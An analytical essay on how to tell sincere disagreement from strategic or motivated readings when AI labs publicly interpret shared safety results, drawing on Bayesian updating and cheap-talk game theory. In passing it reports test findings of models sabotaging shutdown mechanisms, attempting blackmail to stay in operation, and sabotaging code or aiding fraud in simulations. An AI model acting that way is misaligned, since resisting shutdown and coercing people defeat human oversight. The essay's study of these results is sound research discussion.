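# Telling sincere disagreement from strategic interpretation in AI labs' public readings of safety results

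## How a safety result becomes a lab's public statement

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to favour the firms they should restrain. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the company's leaders "aren't faking it". Both men had access to the same public statements, and neither could directly observe what Anthropic's leaders believed. Albergotti based his judgment on long experience of weighing what companies say, which is a reasonable basis for a hunch.

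AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The most important here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The labs and outside groups such as Palisade Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test these models for dangerous behaviour. The labs then describe the results to investors, regulators, rivals and their own staff, who will act on those descriptions. Two labs often describe the same result differently, and outsiders want to know whether the labs disagree about the result or are only trying to get different responses from their audiences.

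### Result, belief and statement

A *shared result* is a safety finding or incident that several labs can see, such as a published test or a disclosed failure. In a well-known example from 2025, Palisade researchers gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

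Even a number like that depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 84% of the time in a modified version of the same set-up with a similar warning. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure, while the DeepMind team counted any action except immediately asking for the next problem, even looking around the file system first.

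The *private belief* is the probability a lab's leaders would state if their answer had no consequences. It is hypothetical, because their answer nearly always has consequences. Outsiders don't observe it, and the lab may have no internal record of it.

A lab's *public reading* of a safety result is what it publicly says the result shows. Several people usually contribute to it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Four people wrote the main report, two more reviewed it inside the company, and METR, an independent evaluation group, also reviewed it. That process is careful by the standards of corporate speech, but the phrase still doesn't specify a number. Someone who puts the risk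 at one in a thousand could sign it, and perhaps so could someone who puts it at one in fifty.

Labs can differ at two steps, when they infer a belief from a result and when they choose what to say publicly given that belief. Labs show *sincere divergence* when their public readings differ because their private beliefs differ. A *strategic reading* is one that a lab chooses for its effect on an audience rather than to report what it believes.

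### How a result should move a belief

The standard account of the inference is Bayes' rule, and its simplest version uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the new result, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In symbols, for hypotheses A and B and evidence E:

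P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Suppose a tenth of the patients in a clinic have some disease, so the odds of a given patient being sick are 1 to 9. A positive blood test is six times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

Evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis only through the likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* emphasizes. But the ratio rests on background claims about how the test works. A white-cell count bears on a diagnosis only for a doctor who already has a view of how each disease changes white-cell counts. Doctors mostly share that view for blood tests. No comparable shared view exists yet for tests of misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*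 describes such tests as still nascent and explains that they are harder than tests of ability because the tester has to establish whether a model *will* misbehave given the chance, not merely whether it can.

The shutdown experiments illustrate this. Suppose sabotage is about as probable if the model cannot tell which instruction takes priority as it is if the model wants to survive. Then the likelihood ratio is close to one, and 79 sabotaged runs out of 100 hardly shift the odds between the two explanations. The Google DeepMind team argued roughly this way. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that obeying the shutdown took priority over the maths, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all of 1,000 runs. It still complied when they told it that they would wipe it and install a newer model in its place. They concluded that nobody should change their view of self-preservation much based on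 this environment alone, though they did not rule it out.

A commenter under the team's post accepted the data but rejected the conclusion. The commenter argued that the model had still worked out that avoiding shutdown helps it reach its goal, which was the worrying part, and that an explicit instruction had only outweighed that reasoning for now. Someone on the team's side replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is weak evidence of a general drive. Neither side had anything obvious to gain from the disagreement.

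Bayes' rule also compares only the hypotheses someone has thought of. A reader who considers only "survival drive" and "fluke" will take 79 runs out of 100 as strong support for a survival drive. If the reader adds "confusing instructions" as a third hypothesis, the same data lead to a different conclusion.

### Why two labs may read one result differently

Five explanations recur, and more than one can be true of the same pair of labs.

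- *Different priors.* Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, yet Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50% and LeCun says he isn't worried, as Alexander (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*; one alarming test could leave them almost as far apart as before.
- *Different views of what the test measures.* When OpenAI (2025) ran its hallucination tests on two Claude models, in a joint exercise with Anthropic, the models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time, which one reader can take as honesty about uncertainty and another as a failure to be useful (OpenAI's write-up took it as both).
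- *The same belief with different stakes.* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of AI development, and three weeks later said that the two companies still differ significantly on regulation and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.
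- *A strategic reading.* A lab's leaders privately think that a test failure has one chance in five of pointing to a serious flaw, and they tell investors it is a curiosity of the test.
- *A motivated belief*, which is a belief honestly held but shaped by what it is convenient to believe. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch looks hard for mistakes in a test that the model failed, finds one, and would never have looked had the model passed.

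Two labs can agree on the facts and still disagree about a safety result because they see different stakes. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm if the lab carries on and the danger is real, and C the loss from pausing unnecessarily. Pausing is worth it when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. At p = 5%, H has to be more than 19 times C. Two labs that would both say 5% in private can therefore differ on whether the same result is alarming or tolerable, without either misreporting its view. Altman's and Amodei's public positions are compatible with their holding similar probabilities, but whether they do is unknown.

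A lab may interpret a safety result differently because it weighs the harms differently, but it can be hard to tell where this ends and strategy begins. A strategic interpretation would change with the audience, whereas a lab that simply weighs harms differently would give the same interpretation even to people who had no way to benefit it.

Motivated belief would pass that test too, which makes it harder to detect than a lie. In *When Beliefs Yield*, the psychologists Cohen, Aronson and Steele concluded that people resist contrary evidence partly because they want to maintain their identity. Employees of a company that describes itself as careful, or as the one that brings AI to everybody, presumably get such an identity from working there, though the research was not about companies.

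The labs currently address several audiences at once, with money at stake. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a paper calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, released a new flagship model and filed for a stock listing within the same two weeks in June 2026. By September the Associated Press was asking what the two companies had to gain from their warnings, in a story ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Its answers included investors' money, influence ahead of the midterm elections, and a say in the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI's spokesperson said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

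A motive like the stock listing is weaker evidence than it looks. The listing was coming whether or not the leaders were truly alarmed, so its likelihood ratio in the odds rule is near one.

A change of tone between audiences also says little about whether a speaker is sincere. Altman gave Axios two interviews four days apart. In one he called the next generation of models "sobering for everybody", and in the other he said there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* compares the two and finds no outright contradiction, which seems right, since a person can believe both. But he still chose what to stress in each interview, and much strategic speech would consist of such choices.

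A lab is made up of many people, though the discussion so far has treated it as having a single view. In November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the summary in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), some of the debate was over whether to train new models at all. If the leaders of such a company say that its risks are manageable, they may be reporting their own view accurately but misdescribing their staff's. Private belief, as defined here, means the belief of the people who decide, and even they can be split. By Alexander's account, Amodei led a safety faction inside OpenAI in the years after 2017 against a business faction around its president, Greg Brockman, and usually lost. OpenAI as a whole probably had no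 single belief in those years, even though one faction usually won. It also matters who is speaking. The shutdown post came from DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, and a team's blog post commits Google to much less than a chief executive's speech would.

### Why the explanation matters

Honest disagreement calls for better evidence. If two labs start with different priors, enough evidence with a strong likelihood ratio will bring their views together, so long as neither prior is zero and they agree on how the test works. If they disagree about the test, someone can build a better one. Researchers took this approach in the shutdown dispute. The DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they removed less of the resistance than DeepMind's wording did. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance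 in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In its experiments, both the clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown and its position in the prompt affected resistance.

When a lab's public reading of a result is strategic, the remedy is to change the lab's incentives or penalize it. More data will not change a statement that never reflected what the lab believed, and may just give the lab more material to select from. But a regulator who punishes a lab for an honest reading that turned out wrong gives every lab a reason to publish vaguer readings or fewer tests.

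These remedies don't quite fit motivated belief, because the person holding it is sincere but handles the evidence unfairly. Outside reviewers with no stake in the launch can help. Where labs agree on the probabilities but weigh the harms differently, no experiment will settle the disagreement, because it is a political question about who bears the risk.

Shared evidence can fail to bring people together when it is mixed and each side judges it as favouring their own view, which psychologists call *biased assimilation*. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies, one seeming to confirm their view and one seeming to refute it. Both groups came away more convinced of their original view.

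The finding that people judge evidence more favorably when it supports their views (biased assimilation) has held up better than the finding that their views then move further apart (polarization). Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies, with polarization appearing in the attitude change that people *reported*. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments and found no sign that contrary information pushed people further in the opposite direction. Researchers also dispute what polarization would prove, since Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarize too.

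A gap between two labs' public statements does not by itself show biased assimilation, because different priors, different stakes or a strategic reading would produce the same gap. To detect the bias, an observer would need to know what each lab's leaders believed before the result and how they judged its quality, and their public statements are a poor guide to either.

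## How honest labs can draw opposite conclusions from one result

Suppose two labs read the same test report, in which a model took a harmful action in 30% of runs. Before the test, Lab A thought there was a 20% chance that the model was seriously misaligned. It considers this result six times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one, so its odds of misalignment rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. Lab B started at 5% and thinks the test is artificial, so it considers the result only 1.5 times as likely from a misaligned model. Its odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, a probability of about 7%. Neither lab has lied or made an arithmetic error, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 15 percentage points to about 53.

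Both the priors and the ratios contribute to the new gap:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Each lab uses its own ratio | 60% | 7% | 53 points |
| Both labs use 6 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| Both labs use 1.5 | 27% | 7% | 20 points |

Even with a shared ratio, the gap between the labs widens at first, partly because it is measured in percentage points. A shared ratio multiplies both labs' odds equally, so Lab A's odds stay 4.75 times Lab B's. Three independent results, each with a shared ratio of six, would bring Lab A to 98% and Lab B to 92%. When each lab uses its own ratio, a single result leaves Lab A's odds 19 times Lab B's.

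Lab B's low ratio could reflect reasonable doubt about the test rather than stubbornness. Suppose both labs agree that, if the test works, a misaligned model gives a result this bad 60% of the time and a sound model 10% of the time. Lab B also thinks there is a 60% chance that the scenario is so contrived that a sound model would do as badly as a misaligned one. For Lab B, a sound model then gives the bad result with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

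*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents sabotaging code and helping with fraud in simulations. The researchers write that how much such a transcript should change anyone's view of deployment risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves the same way in a test as outside one. They chose their main cases from runs in which the model never mentioned being in a test, but they concede that this is far from enough to rule out that it noticed. They also searched for failures, often with details tailored to particular models. A determined search may turn up a failure even in a fairly sound model, so finding one is weaker evidence that the model is unsound. Two competent researchers could disagree about how much weaker, with little beyond their own judgement to support either estimate.

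### Why more data may not close the gap

Repeating the test would not persuade Lab B, because it doubts the test itself, and repetition doesn't make a contrived scenario any less contrived. However many times the test gives the same result, Lab B's combined ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, and its probability cannot pass about 8%. If each new test were independent of the last, ten results with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise that probability from 5% to 75%. Lab A approaches certainty as the results repeat, but only because it has no such doubt. If it gave even a 5% chance to the scenario being contrived, its probability could never pass 83%.

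The classical argument, stated strongly by the statistician Leonard Savage, is that shared evidence brings people's beliefs closer together. It assumes that people know how probable each kind of evidence is under each hypothesis. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) examined what happens when people are slightly unsure of those probabilities.

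In the simplest version of their model, two people watch an endless public series of results, each of them good or bad. Put in terms of a safety test, let r be the share of bad results in the long run. Each person has a probability density f for r if the model is misaligned, and another if it is sound. Both people eventually learn r exactly, chance variation stops mattering, and each ends with

posterior odds = prior odds × f(r | misaligned) / f(r | sound)

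The key condition is *full support*: each person considers every value of r possible under either hypothesis. The ratio on the right is then finite, so nobody becomes completely certain, and some disagreement lasts forever except in rare coincidences. The two people still disagree about what bad results mean, even though they agree about how often such results will occur in future.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that two people can be arbitrarily close to certain about how a test works and still, for some patterns of remaining doubt, end up with beliefs a fixed distance apart. In their example, each person is almost sure that r will fall in one of two narrow bands, one for each hypothesis, but allows a very small probability that the results carry no information. The two people's bands lie close together but don't overlap, so each is nearly sure beforehand of learning the truth and nearly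 sure that the other won't. Whatever r turns out to be, at least one of them finds it outside the expected bands, decides that the results are uninformative and goes back to the prior. If they started at one third and two thirds, they finish at least a third apart.

This result holds for only some kinds of small doubt. In a broad class of cases, it depends on how fast a person's probability density falls as r moves away from the value they expect. A large disagreement can survive as the doubt shrinks if the density falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but the disagreement vanishes if the density falls as fast as a normal distribution's. When the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs also come close together for a long stretch before they diverge. No lab will have infinite data, so that stretch may matter more in practice than the limit. The theorem undercuts the inference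 that one of two labs must be insincere if they still disagree after years of seeing the same results, though it doesn't predict that labs will disagree forever.

A hypothesis can become less credible as more results seem to support it. Traces of nuclear material at one site are strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and traces at three sites look conclusive. But if inspectors find traces everywhere in the country, they start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if every model fails a safety test, researchers may suspect that the test is faulty.

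A different test can change Lab B's estimate more than any number of repeats of the first test. Suppose Lab B thinks a second test has only a 10% chance of being contrived, and its doubts about the two tests are unrelated. An equally bad result on the second test then has a ratio of four and raises Lab B's estimate from 7% to 24%.

### Differences of opinion and differences of interest

A lab that sincerely disagrees with its audience still has reasons to control what evidence the audience sees. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing but start from different priors. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence and may then withhold what they find. The further apart the two opinions are, the harder the adviser looks and the more they withhold.

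A simplified example shows why. Lab B puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 5%, while the regulator it advises puts it at 20%. Both want the level of caution to match the real danger. This time they agree about the test. A misaligned model fails it with probability 60% and a sound one with probability 10%. A pass would lower the regulator's estimate to 10%, and a failure would raise it to 60%. Lab B thinks a pass is much more probable, so it expects the regulator's estimate to fall to about 16% on average. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. It involves no deception, because the lab expects the evidence to support its view.

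Suppose the model fails. Lab B honestly raises its probability to 24%, but if it publishes the failure, the regulator will go to 60%, which Lab B considers far too high. If Lab B says nothing and the regulator doesn't know about the test, the regulator stays at 20%, close to Lab B's 24%. So Lab B can withhold the failure believing this helps the regulator make a better decision by the regulator's own standards.

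A more suspicious regulator might think there was an even chance that the lab had run the test. Silence would then be mildly bad news, raising the regulator's estimate to about 27%, which Lab B still prefers to 60%. A lab that really has no result faces the same suspicion and can escape it only by running the test and showing a pass. This gives it a second reason to gather evidence, the motive to "avoid prejudice".

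Lab B's silence is strategic, but it comes from a sincere disagreement. In the usual models of talk that carries no penalty, the speaker wants a different outcome from the audience. An outsider would see selective publication whether the lab held a different opinion or wanted a different outcome, but the two might be distinguishable before the result is known. A lab that shared the regulator's 20% prior and only wanted lighter rules would expect a test to leave the regulator at 20% on average, so it would have less to gain from running one. Eagerness to run a public test whose outcome is still open is therefore some evidence of a sincere opinion, though labs also run tests for publicity and to fix their products.

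A regulator also shouldn't avoid advisers who disagree with it. Che and Kartik found that a decision maker with a wide choice of advisers does best to pick one with a somewhat different opinion, because the adviser's extra effort outweighs the loss of candour.

### Motivated belief

Lab B might have reached its 60% doubt about the first test even with no launch at stake, or it might have reached it because the alternative was to delay one. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat beliefs somewhat like goods, which people hold partly for the confidence, relief from anxiety, sense of being moral or group membership they bring. People trade accuracy for these benefits, usually without noticing, by giving good news more weight than bad or by avoiding finding out. Some of this is useful, since optimism can keep people working at a long project, which may be why a young company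 would have a lot of it. When colleagues share a motivated belief, it can survive a good deal of contrary evidence.

One way to tell motivated belief from honest error is to check whether the belief changes when changing it is convenient. Bénabou's lecture slides *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (2014) describe motivated beliefs as resistant to evidence but responsive to what the believer stands to gain or lose. A fixed mental shortcut, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when reading a blood test, should stay much the same when the stakes change. If a lab became more relaxed about one type of test each time a launch approached, with no new evidence about the test, honest error would be a poor explanation.

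Attacking a test after failing it is weaker evidence of strategic interpretation than it seems. If Lab B applies Bayes' rule without bias, it will raise its probability that the scenario is contrived from 60% to 88% when it sees the bad result. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that economists do something similar, and that one who believes peer effects are small will tend to distrust a study that finds them.

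The lab's response to a pass is more informative. On Lab B's own assumptions, a pass should lower its probability of serious misalignment only from 5% to 3.4%. A lab that dismisses failures on a test as artefacts but presents passes on the same test as strong proof of safety isn't using one consistent set of probabilities. An outsider could check this more easily if labs said in advance how much weight they would give each outcome. The inconsistency still wouldn't show whether the lab was fooling itself or only other people.

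Telling motivated belief from lying requires evidence of how people act when they think nobody is watching. A liar privately acts on a belief that contradicts the public statement, while a motivated believer acts on the convenient belief they stated. Internal risk memos and private precautions would help distinguish the two, but outsiders rarely see them. Paying people to be accurate may not distinguish them if motivated beliefs respond to incentives, because the payment may change the belief itself. A motivated believer who gives a more sober answer once money depends on it would then look the same as a liar who starts telling the truth.

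An outsider probably can't tell whether a single public statement reflects honest error, motivated belief or lying. One statement may also involve all three, if an analyst misjudges the test, a manager believes the analyst too readily, and a press officer publishes the conclusion knowing it is wrong.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so the tests could run. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the exercise is now interesting mainly for how the two labs described it.

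The Claude models did best in OpenAI's tests of whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios, designed with the outside evaluation group Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, a model learned that its research funding depended on a measured success rate staying low, and the testers checked whether it would plant bugs to lower the figure. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

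Anthropic tested the models with automated investigators built on Claude and with handwritten scenarios. It judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but wrote that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model", as quoted by VentureBeat. Those three were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave it the opportunity and a strong enough incentive. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that "no model we tested was egregiously misaligned", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*.

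OpenAI and Anthropic described what such tests show in nearly the same way. OpenAI wrote that the environments were difficult by design and that nobody should take the results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic said it wanted to know what harmful actions models might try, and was not focusing on "the real-world likelihood of such opportunities arising". Both published evidence without the likelihood ratio used in the odds rule. Lab A and Lab B could accept every figure in both reports and still hold estimates of 60% and 7%.

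There were good technical grounds for that caution. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, which makes comparisons between companies hard. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the transcripts, and most of its set-ups departed from OpenAI's recommended practice in ways that may have held back OpenAI's reasoning models. But two companies that preferred not to embarrass each other would have had reason to be just as cautious, so the caution is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic ranked a rival's model above its own flagship, and OpenAI praised Claude's handling of instructions. Both are better evidence of candour, although each lab knew that the other was about to publish a report on it.

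OpenAI and Anthropic differed more in their emphasis than in their caveats. OpenAI took Anthropic's results as outside confirmation that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are safer, and added that its newly launched GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses. Anthropic's researchers were not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control by any of the models, but remained somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) in all of them except o3. Both accounts fit the same results and each could be sincere, although OpenAI's was also good for sales.

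The labs later came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (2026). According to a summary of that report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the draft would have been legally binding, covered only released models and barred each company from keeping the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a second-hand account that the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". The persuasion motive would have given a lab that expected good results a reason to sign. But Ehsan points out that a rival's testers might learn trade secrets, and that a written warning from them could become evidence in a lawsuit. Either worry could have stopped a lab that was entirely confident in its models.

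## Cheap talk models of what a costless statement can convey

A lab that has run a test can hide the result but would find it hard to fake one. A lab that only comments on a shared result has more freedom, because it can call the result alarming or unremarkable and nobody can prove that its leaders think otherwise. Economists call this kind of statement *cheap talk*, meaning that it costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be verified. Cheap talk is worthless when speaker and listener want opposite things and reliable when they want the same thing. The interests of labs and their audiences usually overlap only in part.

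Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of the cases in between. Its simplest version, applied to a lab, has a risk level t that can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable beforehand. The lab knows t, so t is also its private belief. A regulator doesn't know t and has to choose a level of caution, a. The regulator wants a to equal t, and the lab wants it to equal t + b:

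regulator's loss = (a − t)²

lab's loss = (a − t − b)²

The number b is the *sender's bias*, the distance between the conclusion a speaker wants the audience to act on and the one its own information supports. A lab with a bias of 0.05 that puts the risk at 0.50 would like the regulator to act as if the risk were 0.55, perhaps because it expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. The lab doesn't want a panic, though, so it would rather the regulator believed its real estimate of 0.50 than 0.70.

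### Why exact numbers fail and rough ones work

If the regulator took numbers at face value, a lab that believed 0.50 would say 0.55. A regulator who knew the lab's bias would subtract 0.05, so the lab would say 0.60, and the regulator would subtract 0.10. No discount works, because the lab can always offset it by reporting a slightly higher number. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an *equilibrium*, a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour if the other doesn't change.

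Rough messages work because they make a small exaggeration impossible. If the regulator recognizes only "low", "middle" and "high", a lab in the middle of the middle range that says "high" pushes the regulator much further than it wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium takes this form. The range of t splits into intervals, and the lab reveals only which interval t is in. (Their proof contained some mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired, but the theorem was correct.)

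The boundaries between intervals come from a condition that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, works through. A regulator who learns only that t is in some interval chooses the midpoint. A lab exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action it wants has to be halfway between the two midpoints. If tₙ is the boundary, and tₙ₋₁ and tₙ₊₁ are its neighbours, this gives

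tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when NL + 2N(N−1)b = 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, and one of 0.05 allows three. At 0.25 or above, there is only one interval, so the lab's words convey nothing.

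With b = 0.05, the three intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cutoffs are at 0.133 and 0.467. The regulator responds to the three messages with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An alarm from this lab is vague, since "high" covers more than half the range, while "low" is quite precise. It makes sense that the regulator learns more from a reassurance when the lab leans towards alarm.

Even these rough messages reduce the regulator's typical error (the root of the average squared error) from 0.29 to 0.13. If the lab could bind itself to tell the exact truth, its own average loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025, which is one reason an honest or mildly biased lab might welcome evidence that outsiders can check.

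A bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, but the regulator might get fewer. There is also an equilibrium with two intervals, and there is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the lab could say anything and the regulator ignores it. Economists usually focus on the most informative equilibrium, partly because both sides prefer it in this version of the model, but a particular lab and regulator may not have reached it.

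### A disagreement that does not exist

Now suppose two labs both know t. Lab C has an upward bias of 0.05, towards caution, and Lab D has a downward bias of 0.05, towards deployment. Lab D's intervals are the mirror image of Lab C's, with cutoffs at 0.533 and 0.867. For now, each lab speaks as though the audience will hear no one else.

If both labs privately believe 0.5, Lab C sends its top message, which implies an average belief of 0.73, and Lab D sends its bottom message, which implies 0.27. The audience infers a gap of 0.47 although the labs agree. Both labs are behaving as a well-informed listener would expect, and each has a bias of only a twentieth of the scale.

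The example is also the worst case. The apparent gap depends heavily on where the shared belief happens to fall:

| Both labs' belief | Lab C's message suggests | Lab D's message suggests | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.07 ("low") | 0.27 ("low") | −0.20 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.30 ("middle") | 0.27 ("low") | 0.03 |
| 0.467 to 0.533 | 0.73 ("high") | 0.27 ("low") | 0.47 |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.73 ("high") | 0.70 ("middle") | 0.03 |
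| 0.867 to 1 | 0.73 ("high") | 0.93 ("high") | −0.20 |

The large gap appears for only about 7% of possible beliefs. For two thirds of them, the gap nearly disappears once the listener allows for each lab's bias. At the extremes it changes sign, and the lab that wants more caution seems less worried, because the audience discounts Lab D's "low" and Lab C's "high". Averaged over all values of t, the gap is exactly zero. A bias that the audience knows about makes a lab's statements less precise, but it can't shift the audience's beliefs on average.

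Lab C uses a stronger word than Lab D for 73% of possible beliefs and never uses a weaker one. Someone who rated how alarming the labs' press releases sound would therefore find a consistent difference, even though the labs agree about everything except what they want the audience to do.

### Hearing both labs

A listener who hears both messages can learn much more by combining them than by averaging them. If t is 0.5, Lab C says "high", which means that t is above 0.467, and Lab D says "low", which means that t is below 0.533. Together, these seemingly conflicting messages place t in a band 0.067 wide, which is narrower than any other pair of messages from the two labs could.

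The narrow band is reliable only if each lab thinks it is speaking alone. If the labs expected the listener to combine their statements, they would speak differently. At t = 0.4, Lab C is supposed to say "middle", and the listener, combining that with Lab D's "low", would choose 0.30. By saying "high" instead, Lab C would move the listener to 0.50, much closer to the 0.45 it wants. Lab C would exaggerate in this way for any t between 0.35 and 0.467, and Lab D would do the same in the other direction.

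*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) shows what can happen when two experts know about each other. Both know t, they have opposite biases, and they speak publicly and in turn. Lab D speaks first and names a number, which Lab C can then accept or object to by naming another. The listener ignores an objection unless it is at least 0.10 (twice Lab C's bias) above Lab D's number. If Lab D truthfully says 0.50, Lab C would like 0.55, but the smallest objection that counts is 0.60, which is no better for Lab C than 0.50, so Lab C accepts. If Lab D says 0.46 instead, Lab C objects with 0.56, and Lab D ends up worse off than if it had told the truth. In this equilibrium the listener learns t exactly whenever it is below 0.9.

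The labs in that arrangement agree in public, even though they have the same beliefs and biases that made them look 0.47 apart when each spoke alone. The apparent disagreement between two labs therefore depends partly on whether each expects its audience to be listening to the other.

Hearing from labs with opposite biases helps even when each lab alone would convey nothing, provided at least one of them isn't an extremist (a lab with a bias of 0.5 or more). The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal t completely.

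In this model, a second expert who is biased in the same direction as the first adds nothing. Krishna and Morgan give an example with upward biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The listener's average squared error is 0.0083 after hearing only the less biased expert, but rises to at least 0.0247 if both experts speak, know about each other and influence the listener. So if two labs would both profit from public alarm, or both from calm, their agreement is poor corroboration.

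Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the question has more than one dimension, two senders can generally reveal everything, however large their conflict with the listener. The listener relies on each sender only for the combination of facts on which their interests don't conflict. If one lab cared only about how people see misuse and another only about how they see loss of control, the listener could ask each lab about the other risk. But Wolitzky points out that the result requires few enough restrictions on which combinations of facts are possible, and two labs with the same commercial interests wouldn't provide the independent directions of bias it needs.

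Even a single lab that always wants to sound as safe as possible may be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky illustrates this with a seller of two goods who only wants to make a sale. Praise for either good means nothing, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind after the 2025 cross-evaluation, when it said it was more concerned about misuse than about sabotage. The argument is fragile, however, because even a slight preference about which risk people worry about might decide a lab's answer.

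### One statement, two audiences

A public reading of a safety result reaches both investors and regulators, who may react in opposite ways. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, examined when addressing both audiences at once makes a speaker more credible and when it makes honest talk impossible.

In their model, there are two possible truths and each audience has two possible responses. For each audience and each possible truth, the *truth gain* is what the speaker gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A speaker can be credible to one audience in private only if neither of that audience's truth gains is negative. In public, the two audiences' truth gains are added together for each possible truth, and only these sums must not be negative.

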